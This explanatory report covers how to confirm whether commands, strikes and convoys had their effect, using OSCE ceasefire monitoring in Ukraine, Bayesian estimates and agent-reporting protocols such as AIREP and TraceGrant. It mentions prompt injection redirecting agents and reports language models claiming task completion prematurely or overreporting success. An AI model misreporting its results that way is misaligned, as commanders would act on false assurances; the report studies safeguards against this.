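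To judge whether a unit obeyed, an observer also has to know what the unit would otherwise have done. A battalion that had been firing 50 shells a day and stops within minutes of the order has probably obeyed it. If the battalion had not fired for a week, its silence on the eighth day is almost no evidence of obedience. The evidence is most convincing when a unit has an enemy column in range after the order and lets it pass.

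It is easier to show that a unit broke an order to hold fire than that it obeyed. One observed shot is enough to show a breach, but a lack of reported shots is weak evidence of obedience if monitors miss many shots. Suppose monitors notice three shots in every ten, and a battalion fires five times in breach of the order. The chance that they notice none of the five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, and they would then report full compliance.

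### Ceasefire monitors in Ukraine before 2022

The OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine shows what such monitoring can achieve on a large scale. A "full and comprehensive" ceasefire took effect there on 27 July 2020, but in 2021 the monitors observed almost 94,000 violations, or more than 250 a day, according to UATV. They also found 1,892 weapons on the wrong side of agreed withdrawal lines and recorded 91 civilian casualties.

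These figures clearly show that the firing had not stopped. They are much weaker evidence of how hard the two sides were fighting, because almost any shot or explosion could count as a violation. On 28 January 2021 the monitors recorded 464 violations, more than a quarter of their total for those two weeks, and attributed most of them to a live-fire exercise. An exercise in a prohibited area breaks a ceasefire, but it is not an attack. In October the count rose from 4,193 in one fortnight to 5,523 in the next, according to the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (2021). The totals alone do not show whether the rise came from more combat, more exercises or a change in what the monitors could hear.

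The monitors often could not classify the explosions they heard. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM records 812 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine over weekend* (2021) reports that they recorded 139 explosions in Donetsk region over one October weekend and listed 138 of them as "undetermined". An observer who hears a bang beyond a ridge at night may be unable to tell a gun firing from a shell landing. The mission attributed 1,133 explosions to rocket launchers, artillery, mortars or tanks in 2021, but that number is best read as a minimum because so many others stayed unclassified.

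The mission also did not set out to decide who was to blame. In its status report of November 2021, it wrote, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts". A shot from a particular village could mean that headquarters had never passed on the order to cease fire, that a local commander ignored it, or that a nervous soldier fired at a noise. The count is the same in each case, so it cannot show where the order failed.

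The parties also controlled much of what the monitors could see. The OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) covers the second half of 2020, when the pandemic gave the armed groups in the east another reason to turn patrols away.

| Eastern Ukraine | January to June 2020 | July to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 6,926 | 5,112 |
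| Patrols that met restrictions | 659, about 10 percent | 193, about 4 percent |
| Patrols in the part of Donetsk region outside government control | 1,501 | 861 |
| Refusals of access in the south of that area | 153 | 41 |

The mission warned against reading the fall in refusals as a great improvement in access. It had sent fewer patrols overall, and fewer of them to places where it was usually refused entry, which lowered both the number and the percentage of refusals. About 93 percent of the restrictions were in areas outside government control. Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) gives a similar figure, 96 percent, for the year as a whole. The annual total was 851 in 2021, so the half-year drop did not last.

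The shortage of patrols affected the count of ceasefire violations less than other monitoring, because the mission kept sending similar numbers of patrols to the front line to record violations. Visits to weapons storage sites became very rare, and monitors could check border areas outside government control only irregularly. Some residents would not talk about incidents because they had "orders" or lacked permission, which made it harder to confirm casualties. Monitors could use drones to see past a closed checkpoint, but the drones were shot at and had interference with their satellite navigation. The mission left most of that interference out of its count of restrictions.

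An empty entry in the mission's records could therefore mean that a village was quiet or that the monitors could not use a road. The mission itself said that its observations in the border areas outside government control did not fully amount to "comprehensive and independent monitoring".

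## What to conclude and report when the effect is not confirmed

An agent reporting on a strike, a convoy or a battalion can leave its commander as unsure as a blank entry in a ceasefire monitor's records would. The agent can avoid this by estimating how likely the effect is, given the evidence so far, and recording what has and hasn't been observed.

### The chance that an accepted command had its effect

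After the server accepts the command, every later stage still has to work, so the probability of the effect is the product of the probabilities of those stages. Each is a conditional probability, meaning that it applies to cases in which the earlier stages worked:

P(effect, given the receipt) = P(link) × P(vehicle) × P(munition) × P(effect, given all three)

The table works this out for the strike on the enemy radar, with invented figures.

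| Stage | What has to happen | Probability if the earlier stages worked | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The command reaches the drone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Vehicle | The drone flies to the target and releases its bomb | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Munition | The bomb reaches the radar and explodes | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Effect | The explosion puts the radar out of action | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The strike is about as likely to fail as to succeed, even though none of these figures looks alarming. If the server accepts 98 of every 100 such commands, the chance of success was already about 0.50 before the receipt arrived, so the receipt has barely changed the estimate.

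The same figures show where a failure probably lies. Of 100 such strikes, about 49 fail: 10 because of the link, 4 because of the drone, 13 because of the bomb, and 22 because the bomb explodes without disabling the radar. Resending the message can help only with the 10 link failures.

The calculation does not assume the stages are independent, but each figure has to come from similar conditions. A munition's reliability on a test range is a poor guide to its performance under jamming, as Ukraine found with Excalibur shells. If jamming cut the munition figure from 0.85 to 0.10, the product would fall to 0.06.

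### What a sensor adds

A camera on a second drone detects 80 percent of real effects and wrongly reports an effect after 10 percent of failed strikes. In 1,000 strikes like this one, about 509 succeed, and the camera detects 407 of them. It also reports an effect after 49 of the 491 failures, so a report of an effect is right in 407 of 456 cases, or about 89 percent. If the camera observes the target and reports no effect, there is still about a 19 percent chance that the strike worked.

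A listening post that monitors the radar's pulses could have the same error rates as the camera, but with independent errors. If both report the effect, the probability that it occurred rises to about 98.5 percent. A second camera that always copied the first camera's result would add no information. If it copied half the time and produced an independent result otherwise, two positive reports would give a probability of about 93 percent.

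| Evidence | Chance that the strike worked |
|---|---|
| Receipt only | 0.51 |
| Receipt, and a reliable report that the drone released its bomb | 0.60 |
| Camera reports the effect | 0.89 |
| Camera reports no effect | 0.19 |
| Camera and independent listening post both report it | 0.985 |
| Camera reports it, and a second camera copies the verdict | 0.89 |
| Camera reports it, and the independent listening post does not | 0.65 |

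The figure of 0.985 is above the 95 percent that the US grade "confirmed" requires, but the grade also excludes inference, and this figure is inferred from assumed error rates. An agent should report it as an estimate and leave the grade to an analyst who has examined the evidence.

Observation also makes the estimate depend less on the guessed stage figures. If all four are 0.05 too high or too low, the estimate from the receipt alone could range from 0.40 to 0.64. After the camera reports the effect, the same errors give a range of 0.84 to 0.93.

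### When silence is evidence

A missing report is informative only if one would probably have arrived had the event happened. In the example, the chance that the drone reached its target and released the bomb is 0.86. Over a clear link, reports of 95 percent of releases might get through. If no report arrives, the chance of a release falls to about 0.23. If a jammer near the target lets only 5 percent of reports through, a missing report lowers the chance only to 0.85. The jamming may be a separate reason to doubt that the strike succeeded, because it can disrupt the bomb's guidance, but the missing report is almost no evidence against a release.

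The camera's figure of 0.19 applies only if it imaged the radar and showed no damage. If it sent nothing because cloud covered the target or somebody shot down its drone, the estimate should stay near 0.51. A sensor tool should therefore return "no damage seen", "target not visible" and "no contact with the sensor" as three different results. A short message from the sensor every minute also helps, by showing that it is working.

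In *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a draft posted with the IETF, Abak (2026) allows software to record that a deadline passed without a matching acknowledgement, because it observed that, but not to conclude that the order never arrived. The September revision keeps this distinction. The draft concerns orders that stop or restrain an agent's software, but the rule is also useful in a military network, where a missing acknowledgement has similar causes. The order may not have arrived, the reply may be late, two clocks may disagree, or somebody may have lost or suppressed the record.

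### Whether to repeat the action

A low probability of success is not enough reason to strike again. A commander also has to compare the cost of leaving a failure uncorrected with the cost of doing the action twice. On average, a repeat is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × s × F > U + p × D

Here p is the chance that the original action worked, and s is the chance that a repeat would work if the original did not. F is the harm from an uncorrected failure, such as aircraft flying into the coverage of a working radar. U is what any repeat uses up, and D is the extra harm a repeat would do if the original action had already worked.

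For the radar, invented costs of 100 for F, 10 for U and 5 for D, with s at 0.51, give these results:

| Evidence | p | Expected benefit of a repeat | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt only | 0.51 | 25 | 13 | Repeat |
| Camera reports the effect | 0.89 | 5 | 14 | Do not repeat |
| Camera reports no effect | 0.19 | 41 | 11 | Repeat |

Even where the rule favours repeating the strike, it may be better to check with the camera first. Striking again on the receipt alone gains 12.4 units on average. Checking first, and striking again only if the camera shows no effect, gains 16.5. Checking first is therefore better unless the flight and the delay reduce the gain by more than about 4 units.

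Under the same rule, headquarters should sometimes wait. Suppose jamming has cut contact with a convoy that has a 90 percent chance of having arrived. If F is 100, sending a second convoy with the same chance of arriving brings an expected benefit of only 9. If sending it involves a loss of 5, plus another 30 if the first convoy has arrived, because the extra shells were needed by another brigade, the expected loss is 32. Headquarters should therefore wait for the brigade's count.

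The hardest figure to estimate is s, because whatever made the first strike fail may also make the second one fail. If the coordinates were wrong, a second bomb sent to them will miss too, so s is close to zero. Staff then need to find the mistake before anyone fires again. Resending a launch command after its acknowledgement is lost can also cause a duplicate launch, unless the launcher recognises the command number as a repeat.

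The formula also does not authorise a second strike. That strike is a new attack, so somebody has to check again who is near the target. A large F does not make an unlawful attack lawful. Toraman similarly holds that a software authorisation should cover one attempt, and that a verifier should refuse a valid authorisation issued for a different one.

### AIREP's four records

A single log entry marked "strike completed" cannot record all these distinctions. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental protocol with four kinds of record, each of which can have its own signature. The table applies them to the strike.

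| Record | What it reports | For the radar strike |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the system released, blocked or deferred the action, or referred it to a person | Headquarters released the strike |
| Control | That the sender dispatched an instruction, that the receiver got it, or that delivery failed | The server dispatched the command, and the drone received it |
| Execution | The executor's account: executed, failed or suppressed | The drone reports that it released the bomb |
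| Effect | What an observer saw afterwards | A second drone filmed the antenna on the ground |

The sender's report of dispatch and the receiver's report of receipt are separate Control records, so the server cannot report receipt on the drone's behalf. A Decision record can contain the value "kill", which in software normally means stopping a running process. A military version should use a different word.

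Each record also has to list what it does and does not cover. The Control record contains a hash of the authorised action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action the executor reports. If someone changed the coordinates in between, the hashes differ. Matching hashes show only that the two records describe the same action, not that the action took place.

An Effect record labels the observer's relationship to the executor as same party, independent, or unknown. Software accepts a claim of "independent" only if the two parties have separate verified identities and different keys, and the verifier's own policy accepts them as independent. Otherwise the relationship counts as unknown. Different keys alone are not enough, because one party can hold several. These checks are sensible, but they would not catch an error that both parties share, such as one caused by a false navigation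 signal. In that case, the figure of 98.5 percent would be far too high.

AIREP's software then compares the records and gives each check one of five results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SATISFIED | The records supplied meet the condition | The authorised and executed actions match |
| FAILURE | The condition does not hold, or a record reports failure | The drone reports that the bomb stayed on its rack |
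| MISSING | A necessary record is absent | Nobody has supplied an Effect record |
| NOT_EVALUATED | The software lacks something it needs to run the check | There is no list of intended targets, so it cannot check whether the strikes covered them all |
| INDETERMINATE | The records do not settle the answer | One reports a release and another a failure, with nothing to show whether they describe the same attempt |

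If any check results in FAILURE, the overall result is FAILURE. If no check fails but at least one is unresolved, the overall result is INCOMPLETE. A strike with perfect Decision, Control and Execution records but no Effect record would therefore correctly be reported as INCOMPLETE.

AIREP requires an Effect record to refer to a particular Execution record, but a drone that loses its radio may never send one. If a satellite then photographed the wrecked radar, there would be no Execution record to attach the photograph to, and the result would be INCOMPLETE despite the visible damage. A military version would need to let an observation refer directly to the order or the target.

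### TraceGrant's effect receipt

The system in *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also issues an "effect receipt", but the term has a narrower meaning there. The system is designed mainly to stop malicious text in emails or web pages from redirecting an agent. Before the agent starts, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions, required steps and completion conditions.

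An action then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the software checks it against the contract.
2. If the call passes, the software issues a certificate for that exact call, which it can use only once.
3. The tool runs and returns its result.
4. The software checks that the actual call matched the certificate, that the tool returned success, and that the result meets the contract's conditions.
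5. If so, it issues an effect receipt and marks the step as verified.

The agent can report the whole task complete only when each required step has been verified or is excused under the contract. A retry needs a new certificate, which is a good safeguard against an agent that gets "timeout" and calls the launch tool again.

The check in step 4 relies on what the tool returned, which works for an email or a bank transfer because the tool can return the changed record. If the contract for a strike required only the status "accepted", the mission server's reply would satisfy it, and TraceGrant would issue an effect receipt even if the drone had not taken off. AIREP would at least leave the Effect record missing.

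A better contract could reduce the problem. TraceGrant contracts can require queries as well as actions, so a contract could require the agent to get a damage report from a separate reconnaissance tool before it reports the strike complete. The accuracy of the agent's report would then depend on the accuracy of the reconnaissance.

### Words for absent and conflicting evidence

A blank field beside "effect" could mean several things. Toraman requires software that verifies receipts to keep four of them apart:

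| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NOT_CLAIMED | The producer made no claim on the point | The server's receipt contains no claim about damage |
| NOT_PROVIDED | A claim may exist, but the verifier has no acceptable evidence of it | The drone unit mentions a video but has not sent it |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | The point does not arise | Damage, when the order was to photograph a bridge |
| INDETERMINATE | The evidence does not settle the point | The video shows only smoke |

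None of the four means that the effect did not happen. Toraman forbids a verifier from having any code that reports a negative fact about the world that the verifier did not observe. A related rule is that a verifier must not report a fault in one file as a fault in another. All five programs that Toraman examined broke this rule. When given a genuine, complete series of receipts and a forged summary of where the series ended, they reported the series as "tampered". In a military inquiry, anyone able to add one bad file could cast doubt on a unit's genuine records.

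Conflicting evidence needs its own label. Toraman wants both claims kept but defines no code for a conflict. Abak's draft uses CONFLICT for incompatible records about the delivery of an instruction. It uses SUBSTITUTION when sender and receiver hold different content under the same command number, and UNCONFIRMED when no matching record from the receiver has arrived by the cutoff. This report uses "unconfirmed" more broadly, for any effect that nobody has observed or ruled out.

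An agent should report when its sources disagree, as well as the probability it calculates from them. If the camera shows damage but the listening post still detects the radar, the bomb may have hit a decoy. The probability table gives 0.65 for this case, which sounds like a moderately successful strike, so an agent that reported only the number would hide the disagreement, which is the most useful part of the evidence.

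Some systems combine several verdicts into one by a fixed rule. A draft from the IETF (2026) lists four such rules: all sources must agree, any one is enough, a set number must agree, or there must be a quorum based on classes of source. With the camera and the listening post, accepting either source would detect 96 percent of real effects but count 19 percent of failures as successes, while requiring both would lower those figures to 64 percent and 1 percent. A quorum of one camera and one radio receiver would also guard against a decoy that fools every camera but does not transmit. The commander should choose the rule before the strike, because afterwards it is easy to choose the one that gives the answer everyone hoped for.

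### What the developers have tested

The tests so far mostly show that the software handles its records as designed. AIREP passed all 54 of its developer's release checks. One outside programmer has written software that produces AIREP records, and another has written a verifier, which agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. But the two programs used different versions of the protocol, so this does not show that independent products can work together. Abak reports no measurements of speed, large-scale use or how well operators understand the results.

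TraceGrant has more extensive results, all from software tasks such as banking, travel and office work. In 126 cases built to test completion, some with deliberate faults, it detected every execution fault and accepted no false completions. Without effect receipts, it accepted 58.2 percent of false completions. In a separate test with all of TraceGrant's protections on, the language model still claimed completion too early at a rate of 9.78 percent. Liao and colleagues count these claims separately because the final check can still block them. The early claims are a good reason not to let a model choose its own status words.

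Alshammari and Bahsi tested their signed message evidence on 300 synthetic healthcare workflows. In one set of tests, their verifier rejected all 17 faulty cases. Those cases concern who sent and received a message, so they resemble the battalion's order more than the strike.

In the most worrying result for military use, Toraman reports that all five verifiers accepted a contradictory test receipt as valid. The receipt described a critical action that a simulated user had carried out, but its other fields marked the action as real and executed. Somebody could therefore later read the signed record of an exercise as a real strike, or that of a real strike as an exercise. Toraman reported that a fix was in progress. The test cases most relevant here have not yet been written. They include one in which a controller reports success but a witness reports that the action was not completed, and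 one that replays an old observation.

### Status lines for the drone, the convoy and the battalion

A status line should begin with the effect, because a busy officer may read only the first few words. After that it needs the last stage that somebody has reported, who reported it and when, and the time of the next observation. These examples use the three commands from the start:

| Command | Status line |
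|---|---|
| Strike on the radar | "05:50. Damage UNCONFIRMED. Drone reported bomb release at 05:38. Video at 05:44 showed only smoke. No radar pulses since 05:31, before the release, so their absence may have another cause. Next video 05:55. No repeat ordered." |
| Convoy to the brigade | "14:00. Delivery UNCONFIRMED, due 16:00. Depot reports 2,400 shells loaded on 12 trucks. Checkpoint logged 10 trucks at 13:20. No report on the other 2. Brigade's own count to follow." |
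| Battalion to the crossing | "04:30. Occupation UNCONFIRMED, due at dawn. Battalion commander replied WILCO at 22:40. No report of compliance yet. Drone flight over both banks planned for 06:15." |

Without the commander's reply, the battalion's line could contain only "message in the battalion's inbox at 22:10". Under Alshammari and Bahsi's rule, even a claim that the battalion received the message would need a receipt signed by the battalion.

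When evidence arrives, the agent should update the lines and keep stating what is still unknown. If the brigade counts 2,200 shells, the line could become "17:30. Delivery PARTLY CONFIRMED. Brigade counted 2,200 of 2,400 shells. Location of 200 unknown." If the video shows the radar's antenna on the ground, the agent can report visible damage but should add that nobody has yet established whether the radar can still work.

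The software around the agent should fill in the status word, times and sources directly from the records, which limits the harm if the model tends to overreport success. The model can then add a short explanation. An agent may also give an estimate such as "about 0.6", but it should include the figures behind the estimate, because a number alone looks more certain than it is.

### The objection that strict statuses slow operations

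Commanders often have to act before the evidence is complete, and they may do so while an effect is still marked "unconfirmed." The pilots waiting at 06:00 can cross the radar's coverage with the damage unconfirmed if the mission is important enough. If flying into a working radar would do 100 units of harm and calling off the flight would do 20, they should go once the chance that the radar is out of action exceeds 80 percent. Because the status line reads "unconfirmed," they know they are taking this risk, which "strike successful" would have hidden.

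The worry that notices would flood the staff is more serious. At 400 strikes a day, half of them unconfirmed after an hour, a headquarters would get 200 notices a day, and people would soon stop reading them. At Three Mile Island, the alarm that pointed to the leak was one of more than 100. Staff under pressure may also mark actions as confirmed to clear the list.

The remedy is to record every unconfirmed effect but alert people only to the few that matter now. The software could alert staff when another unit's decision within the next hour depends on the effect, when two sources conflict, or when the rule for repeating an action favours a second attempt. If 12 of the 200 strikes meet one of these conditions, the staff get 12 alerts and can look up the rest. Abak lets the organisation choose whether to retry, escalate or notify a person according to the risk, as long as the uncertain results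 stay distinguishable.

The daily summary can also be short. Abak requires a report that claims to account for every instruction to give a count for each result, and the counts must add up to the number of instructions. For 400 strikes, an adapted version might list 190 confirmed, 15 failed, 185 unconfirmed and 10 in conflict. If a clerk left out the unconfirmed strikes, the counts would add up to only 215, making the omission obvious.

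Some effects will never be confirmed, because the enemy holds the site or the evidence has burned. Staff still need to close those tasks eventually, and the software should let them enter "closed, effect never established". A system that marked tasks "complete" after 24 hours would record these unconfirmed effects as successes.
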